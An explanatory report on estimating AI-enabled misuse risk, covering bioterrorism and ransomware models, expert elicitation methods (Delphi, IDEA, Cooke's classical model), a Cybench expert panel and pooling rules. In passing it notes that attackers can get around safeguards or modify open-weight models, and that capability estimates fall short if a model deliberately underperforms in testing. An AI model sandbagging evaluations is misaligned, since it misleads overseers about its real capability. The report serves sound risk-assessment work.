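Righetti's table labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses its figures as success rates.

The annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% at baseline to about 1.0% with AI. The 90% intervals are wide and overlap, ranging from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. Annual deaths rise from about 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to about 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). These figures assume that nobody adds safeguards in response, and they cover only this route to biological harm.

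Breaking the risk into parameters shows where the rise comes from. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. The model also includes a guess that attempts per capable person double in the two less expert groups, since people may be more willing to try something that is more likely to work. Multiplying the central values in the table gives a risk of about 1.4% with AI, or 0.8% if the rate of attempts stays the same. Nearly half of the rise therefore depends on an assumption about motives that cannot be checked by testing an AI model.

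Eleven reviewers then gave their own estimates. Six were subject experts and five were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median for annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are similar to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, so the similarity is weaker support than independent estimates would have given. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

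### Why the central values do not multiply to the reported result

Righetti's estimate is 2,000 deaths a year, although multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The estimate is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. That median need not equal the product of the factors' central values.

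Multiplying the medians of two factors may give neither the median nor the mean of their product. Suppose the number of successful attacks next year is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 90, and the cost of each is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million or $9 million. The medians are 20 attacks and $2 million, which multiply to $40 million. But the nine possible total costs, from lowest to highest, are $10, 20, 20, 40, 90, 90, 180, 180 and 810 million. Their median is $90 million and their mean is $160 million. Multiplying the means (40 attacks × $4 million) gives the correct mean total, but this is reliable only if the factors are independent.

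In Righetti's model, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The model's range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range is skewed, with a long upper tail, so its mean of about 2.7 million is well above its median of 1 million. The 2.5 million in the table is therefore close to the mean. Multiplying 0.15% by the median instead gives 1,500 deaths, which is nearer to the simulated figure.

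The choice between median and mean can change a decision. Righetti values the rise of 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and compares that value with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But 12,000 is a difference between medians. If the simulated distributions are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, so the rise in expected deaths is closer to 50,000 a year. An organisation that sets its limits in terms of expected harm should ask for the mean.

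### Wording the question

Experts who agree about the world can still give different estimates if they interpret the question differently, for example by assuming different levels of attacker access to the AI model. Murray and colleagues told their modellers and panel to assume full access to its dangerous capabilities, reasoning that determined attackers can get around most safeguards or modify an open-weight model. They suggest that later risk models could multiply the risk by the probability of obtaining such access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a multiplier that depends on how a model is released. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into other tools. If vetting customers gave a multiplier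 of 0.25, the $68 million uplift in the ransomware example would fall to $17 million.

The question should also specify which defences to assume, because the answer could differ between today's defences, those likely in a year, and those a government would build after a first attack.

The estimate also depends on how much time people are given. In a survey that Righetti used, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after 12. Without a stated time limit, experts' answers could therefore differ ninefold. Righetti also estimates that of the people who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months but only 8% for a year. An AI model that helped people succeed within three months would therefore help many who would otherwise have given up.

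"Can solve" is also ambiguous, because it could mean once or reliably. Murray and colleagues told experts that it meant more than nine times out of ten. The cybercrime study instead places an AI model on the scale by the hardest task it completes in a single try, which a model can pass by luck. The better definition depends on the attack. A model that succeeds half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, which is good enough for a criminal who can keep trying. A spy who would be exposed by one failure still has only a 50% chance.

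### Choosing the baseline

Modellers can estimate the risk a new AI model adds by comparison with a world before modern AI or with one that already contains other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. For example, Anterola and colleagues found that, for cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy specified a comparison with a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's April 2025 policy named no comparison.

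With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a developer will not release a model that raises the risk by more than 15%, and each new model raises it 10% above the level with the models already available. Every model would pass, but after seven releases the risk would have nearly doubled. With a pre-AI baseline, the second model would fail because it would bring the total increase to 21%.

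But the post-AI baseline is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it will prevent little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one. A government setting a police budget needs to know the total change in risk since before AI. A panel can estimate both quantities if each question specifies the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

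The baseline also depends on which losses are counted. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes what organisations spend on defence. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 10% uplift would add $50 billion to the first figure but less than $2 billion to the second.

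### What the factors leave out

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its builders included. Engineers often add a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in some way nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which will tend to make their estimates too low. Some crimes also span more than one model. A criminal who steals logins and sells them does little direct damage, and most of the harm comes when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues could only roughly estimate that later harm. They suggest linking the seller's model to a model of the buyer, but adding up all nine scenarios could then count the same ransomware attack twice.

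Dependence between factors is harder to correct for. Righetti asks how likely people are to overcome practical obstacles given that they have already succeeded in the laboratory, since such people are probably more capable than average. AI complicates this, because people who succeed only with its help may be less capable. He assumes that this roughly cancels the help AI gives with planning, so the third row of his table does not change. Anterola and colleagues neglect correlation between stages. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although better odds should attract more gangs. They also warn that every factor's estimate will be too low if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability or if the model deliberately underperforms.

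Murray and colleagues also left new defences out of their models, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Even a model that includes new defences can mislead if it covers only one type of target. Suppose small firms improve their security and their ransomware losses fall from $40 million to $20 million, but the gangs move on to large firms and cause $30 million of extra damage there. A model of small firms alone would show losses falling by $20 million, although total losses had risen by $10 million.

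### Are the numbers too precise?

An estimate of 0.15% a year is a product of guesses, though it can look like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber inputs illustrative and decline to give a figure for biological risk because they consider the evidence too thin. Righetti drew on much of the same uncertain evidence and published a figure with a wide interval. They disagree more about whether a range spanning two orders of magnitude helps a decision-maker than about biology.

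Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and losses stay flat, the modellers know they have to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but a much weaker one for epidemics. If the annual risk of an attack is 1%, there is a 90% chance of a decade without one, and if the risk is 0.15%, the chance is 99%. Ten years without an attack would therefore barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

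Estimating the factors separately also shows where people disagree, even if nobody can yet say who is right. If one expert calls the risk of bioterrorism "low" and another calls it "serious", they may discover that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only about how many people would want to cause an epidemic. They could then look for evidence on that question.

Some researchers prefer to combine numbers with qualitative considerations. Righetti cites the risk scholars Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who argued in 2009 that analyses of terrorism should be "semi-quantitative" in this way because attacks are relatively rare. Analysts can explain in writing what a probability doesn't show, such as whether an estimate rests on ten cases or none, or whether a single event might inspire imitators. Murray and colleagues describe a more structured version, in which analysts place each risk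 in one broad band of likelihood and one of severity.

Bands better reflect how finely experts can distinguish probabilities, but they can hide important changes. Righetti's reviewers thought that AI could raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both figures fall within a band of 0.1% to 1%, so the band would not show this sixfold increase. Analysts who use bands to compare the overall levels of different risks should therefore still ask experts for numbers to estimate how much AI changes a particular risk.

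## Collecting estimates in rounds

After choosing the quantities and wording the questions, modellers usually collect the experts' estimates in rounds, using the Delphi method or a variant.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot of this kind at SaferAI. It covered one step of a hypothetical cyberattack, in which criminals have already used deceptive emails to get into a large American company and must now create malware and install it on the company's systems. The experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a language model, given the hardest hacking puzzle the model could solve. The pilot was hurried, but the researchers published the individual estimates and many of the experts' reasons, so readers can see how the experts changed their minds.

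### From Delphi to IDEA

The classical Delphi method combines anonymity, iteration and controlled feedback. Anonymity means the experts do not know who gave which answer, so they have less reason to defer to a senior colleague. Iteration means they answer the same questions more than once and can change an answer without embarrassment. Between rounds, a facilitator sends them a summary of the panel's answers, often with reasons, instead of having them talk to one another directly. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" the method to AI companies for analysing risks, partly because it brings together different viewpoints and lets people take part remotely.

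Consensus is a doubtful goal for a Delphi panel, although early users of the method wanted panels to approach it. Experts' answers can converge because they learned something or because they disliked standing out, and the final numbers may look the same either way. Written summaries can also leave misunderstandings in place. If one expert counts failed attempts as attacks and another doesn't, they could exchange numbers for several rounds without noticing the difference.

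The IDEA protocol keeps the private rounds but adds a conversation between them. Its developers began with requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity, and later refined the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four steps:

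- **Investigate:** Experts clarify the questions, research them and give private estimates. They may consult anyone outside the panel but not one another.
- **Discuss:** They see the whole panel's estimates under codenames and compare interpretations, evidence and reasons.
- **Estimate:** Each expert gives a second private estimate.
- **Aggregate:** An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

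The experts never have to agree, because the formula produces the group's answer. The steps from the first questionnaire to the final estimates usually take two to six weeks for up to 30 questions. The SaferAI pilot completed these steps in a two-hour online workshop.

### The four-part question

When IDEA users want a quantity, such as the number of attacks a gang attempts in a year, they ask for four numbers:

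1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which here means giving intervals that are too narrow. If an expert gives many intervals with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the truth, but usually fewer do. Experts give the extremes first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless bounds, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. Confidence has a lower limit because an expert who is only 40% sure of an interval is implying that the truth probably lies outside it, which experts rarely believe.

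Analysts then rescale everyone's intervals to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that a gang makes between 40 and 100 attempts a year, with a best guess of 60, and is 60% confident in that range. To get a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5:

lower bound = 60 − (60 − 40) × 1.5 = 30

upper bound = 60 + (100 − 60) × 1.5 = 120

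The new interval is 30 to 120. If the lower bound had come out below zero, the analyst would have set it to zero.

Hemming and colleagues have experts choose their own confidence level and convert the intervals afterwards, citing a 2010 experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues that found less overconfidence with this approach. The conversion is crude. If an expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, a 90% interval would have to be about 1.95 times as wide as a 60% interval, so a factor of 1.5 leaves it too narrow. Hemming and colleagues use the simple formula mainly so that experts can compare their answers during the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any converted interval that no longer matches their beliefs.

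For the probability of a single event, IDEA omits the fourth part, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability. The SaferAI pilot also omitted the bounds, so experts gave a single percentage. An expert torn between 30% and 60% could therefore have given the same answer as one fairly sure of 45%. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and an interval around it.

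The four-part question does not eliminate overconfidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish that divers would count and the temperature of the water. Answers to 13 of the questions later became available. Before any discussion, the typical participant's 80% intervals contained the true answer only 69% of the time.

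### Choosing and preparing a panel

Choosing the most distinguished specialists may not produce the most accurate estimates. In the reef study, the 76 participants' age, job title, years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict their accuracy, and the most accurate people were not those whom their peers had recommended. Peers also named 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the typical woman's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man's. This was partly because the women gave wider intervals, but their best guesses were also slightly more accurate.

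The practical guide therefore recommends accepting anyone who can understand the questions, and seeking variety in age, gender, background and specialism. This advice may apply less well to AI misuse. Reef scientists could consult years of monitoring data, whereas someone who has never investigated a cyberattack may not know which obstacles to consider. A record of good answers to similar questions would be a better basis for choosing participants than credentials, but few people have such a record for misuse.

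The guide suggests panels of 10 to 20 people and notes that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. When Hemming and colleagues pooled the estimates of all 58 people who finished the reef study, the result was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine.

For the pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity from universities, think tanks, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, nine attended and seven answered throughout. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question. Participants who could accept payment received $200 each.

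Before the real questions, organisers can set practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as next week's weather or a share price. Practice makes the format familiar and can show people that their intervals are too narrow. The guide also recommends asking at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to check the wording. The pilot had only a short warm-up discussion, and participants were still asking basic questions during the workshop, such as how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had to succeed.

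### What the facilitator does

Between rounds, the analyst looks for errors, such as a number in the wrong box, and plots all the estimates on one graph. The facilitator then picks out contrasting answers and asks what would have to happen for the true value to be that high or that low. The facilitator also keeps the conversation going and clarifies terms, but should not dominate. Written reasons let panel members examine the argument for an unusual number without knowing whose it is, and let later readers check what an estimate was based on.

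One of the reef questions shows why the discussion aims for shared meaning rather than agreement. Participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count, on average, in a two-minute survey of one reef. In one group, all but one participant gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. One comment on this question came from a participant who had written 60 by mistake and changed it to 0.6.

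The guide advises against deleting such outliers unless they are clearly impossible, because an unusual number may come from the one person who knows something important. A facilitator can find out whether the number is an insight or an error by asking for the reasons behind it. Pressing everyone towards the middle would lose that information.

Discussion seems to help, though the evidence is incomplete. In the reef study, 44 people changed at least one best guess, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. A typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% of the time afterward. But when a group's average best guess changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The study also had no comparison group that revised its answers without seeing or discussing anyone else's, so some of the gain may have come from considering the questions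 a second time.

### Seven experts and five puzzles

The pilot's puzzles came from Cybench, the set of 40 hacking-contest tasks that SaferAI also used in its later work. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and presented them in order of difficulty. They told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without a language model, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

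Each task took 15 minutes. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and enter an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. They worked in two separate groups, A and B, because in larger groups some people tend not to be heard. The researchers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and gave each group members from the public and private sectors.

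The table below shows each expert's first and final estimates in percent. The column headings give the fastest human team's time.

| Expert | 7 min | 42 min | 123 min | 244 min | 330 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| A2 | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | – | – | – |
| A3 | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
| A4 | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
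| B5 | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| B6 | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | – | – | – |
| B7 | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |
| Final average | 28 | 36 | 35 | 48 | 58 |

Experts A2 and B6 are presumably the two people who left after the first hour, and the two people the researchers excluded do not appear. The last three columns are therefore based on five people.

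The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve only tasks near the easy end of the table. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a future model that could solve nearly all of Cybench, they reported a range of 40% to 65%.

The experts changed 19 of their 29 estimates, but 12 of these changes were three points or less. The largest change was B6's drop from 75% to 30% on the first task. B6 gave no reason, but such a large drop to a figure close to everyone else's suggests that the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. A1 first gave 55% for the second task, while noting that the puzzle was a "toy" example and that the model would not help malware escape detection. After the discussion, A1 lowered this estimate to 45%.

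A3's change on the fourth task is harder to interpret. A3 first wrote 40%, then moved to 55% after seeing that A1 and A4 had written 55% and 60%. A1 and A4 may have persuaded A3 with a good argument, or A3 may just have wanted to be closer to them. Readers cannot tell which, because the experts wrote down reasons only for their first estimates. Asking the experts to explain each revision in one sentence would have taken little time and recorded why A3 moved.

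### Why the two groups disagreed

By the last task, group A's estimates were between 70% and 75%, and both remaining members of group B estimated 38%. No one's estimate was close to the average of 58%.

The groups disagreed about whether contest puzzles resemble real operations, so both could accept that a model had solved a puzzle and still draw different conclusions about crime. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder puzzles were nearly as complicated as real malware. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, while real malware has to work amid many connected ones. They added that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model.

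Discussion made estimates converge within each group but not between the groups. On the fourth task, the range of group A's estimates fell from 20 points to 5 after discussion, and group B's fell from 3 points to 0, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Each group had also developed its own way of looking at the problem. On the last task, B5 wrote that, after the discussion, the better test was "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" rather than how hard the task was.

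Agreement within a single group is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Murray and colleagues would have reported about 72% for the hardest task, with little disagreement, if they had run only group A, and 38%, with no disagreement, if they had run only group B. To avoid being misled by one group's agreement, organisers can run several groups separately and then show each group the others' reasons before the final estimates.

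It is less clear that discussion caused the split. The groups were small, so group A may have started with more experts who were impressed by puzzles. When the experts gave their first estimates on the second task, after only one discussion, everyone in group A was already at 35% or above and everyone in group B at 30% or below.

Murray and colleagues consider the disagreement one of the pilot's more useful results. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which AI tests matter for real-world harm, rather than how models score on them. They argue that building more contest puzzles would not settle the question, but that uplift studies would come closer.

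### What models can do on Cybench now

A model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical when the panel met. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 tasks, and that the model solved 93% of them on the first try, on average, and all 37 within 30 tries. The company declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between strong models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

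The panel's range of 40% to 65% therefore applies to existing models, provided criminals have full access to their abilities. But it is still a forecast by a few people who had never used such a model, and nobody publishes how often gangs succeed in creating malware.

Developers and outside testers have moved to harder tests that look more like real attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that in June the testing company Irregular released a benchmark whose tasks include gaining higher privileges on a system and reaching a restricted network. For its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlighted results on four other tests, including one based on flaws in the Firefox browser.

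A newer result weakens group B's view that skill at puzzles would mean little in a longer operation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports that a version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. But Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly mastered the puzzles before any model completed all the simulations, so group B was right that the two are different achievements. A new panel would do better to start from the simulations, because the experts would have less to infer.

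### Anchoring, order, fatigue, dropout and conformity

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, even an irrelevant one. In the pilot, everyone saw the 25% baseline before answering, and group B's early estimates included 25%, 25.1% and 25.5%. These experts may have been anchoring, or they may have thought the model was almost no help. The practical guide recommends withholding background data until after the first round. This is difficult for questions about uplift, since experts need a baseline to compare with, but an organiser could first ask them to estimate the baseline themselves.

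People also anchor on their own first answers. Participants in the reef study who stayed for the second round typically changed only 3 of their 13 best guesses. Facilitators try to counter this by asking for evidence against the first answer.

The order of questions can have a similar effect. Some of the pilot's participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. Even so, A1 and A3 both gave lower final estimates for the third task than for the second. A1 explained that the third was more tedious than creative. The usual remedy is to shuffle the questions or give each group a different order. If the average still rises with difficulty, order is a less likely explanation.

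The evidence on fatigue comes more from organisers' experience than from measurements. The guide advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Longer lists can be spread over several weeks or divided between groups. SaferAI planned to ask each of the nine experts in its later study for up to 50 estimates, and 50 would take at least three days at the guide's rate. The pilot had only five questions, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had little time to think about each one.

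Some experts drop out between rounds. Of the 101 people who agreed to join the reef study, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. The 272-expert Delphi on AI risks lost about a fifth of its panel over three rounds. In the reef study, the people who left had been as accurate in the first round as those who stayed. But those who stayed improved, so including the leavers' earlier answers made the final group estimates slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues recommend leaving those answers out and recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group to allow for dropout. Even one departure matters in a very small panel. Group B lost a third of its members when B6 left the pilot.

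Conformity would make a panel look more certain than its members are. In the pilot, the range of estimates within a group never widened after a discussion and usually narrowed. Both conformity and honest persuasion would have this effect. The reef study found little sign of conformity, and its participants were if anything too reluctant to change their estimates. The setting may explain the difference, since reef participants exchanged comments by email over ten days under codenames, while the pilot's experts talked live for five minutes and then had to answer almost immediately.

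The standard protections are codenames, a private second estimate and a clear statement that nobody has to agree. Organisers should also not assume that confident speakers are better informed. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study in which panels used IDEA to judge whether published findings would replicate, cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

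## Combining the estimates of human and simulated experts

The SaferAI pilot took a simple average of the experts' final estimates. Another way of combining them could have given a quite different figure, and the choice matters most when probabilities are small.

### Pooling rules

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a national payment system next year. Their invented answers are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Here is what three common rules make of them:

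| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% |
| Median | 0.1% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The mean is ten times this result and 22 times the median. The rules give much closer results for probabilities in the middle of the scale. For the pilot's five final answers on the hardest puzzle, they give 58%, 59% and 70%.

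The mean of small probabilities depends mostly on the highest answer. Without the expert who said 10%, the mean would fall from 2.2% to 0.29%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.22% to 0.09%, while the mean and median would hardly change. A single answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

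The best rule for combining estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean is correct, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 10% contributes two percentage points. If experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds is better, because such errors tend to cancel when multiplied. The median protects well against misplaced decimal points. Published figures can be hard to compare because studies use different rules. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' probabilities of catastrophe, whereas Righetti reported his reviewers' medians.

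### Averaging guesses or averaging distributions

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call it a common and rather severe mistake to combine experts' ranges by averaging the lower ends and then the upper ends. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is very narrow, 5 to 6, and both experts think the true value almost certainly lies outside it. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives each expert's distribution half the weight, so the combined range runs from about 0 to 11.

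Averaging experts' middle estimates causes similar problems. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 questions from many fields, the error from averaging middle estimates was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling distributions.

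Adding experts to a panel can make its average estimate worse. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. A larger panel is more likely to include an answer extreme enough to dominate the average. This matters more for estimates of the number of gangs or the cost of an attack than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

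### Cooke's classical model

These rules treat all experts equally. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, the analyst gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

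The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit these percentages at least as badly by chance. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that landed in bin k, and pₖ is the share expected if the expert is well calibrated. The analyst then looks up the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T.

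Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The numbers of true answers that fall in Ana's four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives her a T of 0.89 and a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Ben's numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so his 90% ranges miss the truth six times out of ten. His T is 15.0 and his score is 0.0018.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the average over all questions of

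Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the interval that the expert's bin k covers. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as the ranges narrow.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose Ben's information score is 2 and Ana's is 1. Ana would still get 99.6% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. To set the cut-off, the analyst scores the weighted panel as if it were one more expert and picks the value that gives the panel the best combined score on the seed questions. This can leave only one or two members of a large panel with any weight.

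### Does weighting help?

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In 49 studies since 2006 with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that about three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were luck, they randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the scrambled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

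It's harder to show that weighting improves the combined answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the researchers tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, and with the same scoring formula. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi avoided the first problem by setting weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights still beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. They did so because they produced narrower combined ranges, even though equal weights had a slightly better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43.

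This test still used the model's own formula, but Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the middle estimates came to the truth. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted pool of their distributions and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted pool, so weighting reduced the error by only about a further 12%. An organiser with little time would gain more from asking for ranges and pooling the resulting distributions than from writing seed questions.

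The weights can also be unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%.

Calleo points out that the calibration score also assumes the seed questions are independent. Suppose the analyst asks about ransom payments in ten countries, and police break up the largest gang that year. An expert who gave sensible ranges could be too high on all ten questions and look incompetent for failing to foresee one event. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

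Some critics doubt that the relevant expertise can be validly measured, and see little benefit in weighting experts unequally. Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that one such critique did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data are good evidence for fields with many suitable seed questions, which AI misuse does not yet have.

### Why AI misuse has few seed questions

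*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when experts respond but becomes known later. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the classical model probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well, and each one leaves less time for the questions of interest.

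There are no outcomes to ask about for the worst kinds of misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that these catastrophes have not happened and that records of near misses are poor. Even for cybercrime, public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, and ransomware records are too incomplete to provide a reliable failure rate to score estimates against.

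Some seed questions would have clear answers, such as how many victims ransomware gangs will name on their websites next quarter, or how the next AI model will score on a hacking benchmark. But an expert could answer both well and still misjudge how much the model helps a gang. Adding more questions of the same kind also has limited value. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

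### From ranges to a distribution of losses

Murray and colleagues gave their nine ransomware experts equal weight. To combine the answers, they first turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they used PERT, a form of the beta distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

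(a + 4m + b) / 6

The minimum (a) and maximum (b) lie outside the expert's 90% range, so a computer searches for the values that reproduce that range. Suppose an expert's best guess is 60 attempts a year, with a 90% range of 30 to 120. The fitted minimum is about 15 and the maximum about 170, so the mean is (15 + 4 × 60 + 170) / 6, or about 71. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

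The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions, which kept together answers based on the same view of the world. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and another expects 10 attacks costing $100,000 each. Sampling one expert per run gives a total loss of $100 million in half the runs and $1 million in the other half, with a mean of $50.5 million. If each factor were drawn from a separately picked expert, half the runs would give $10 million, which neither expert expects, and the mean would fall to about $30 million.

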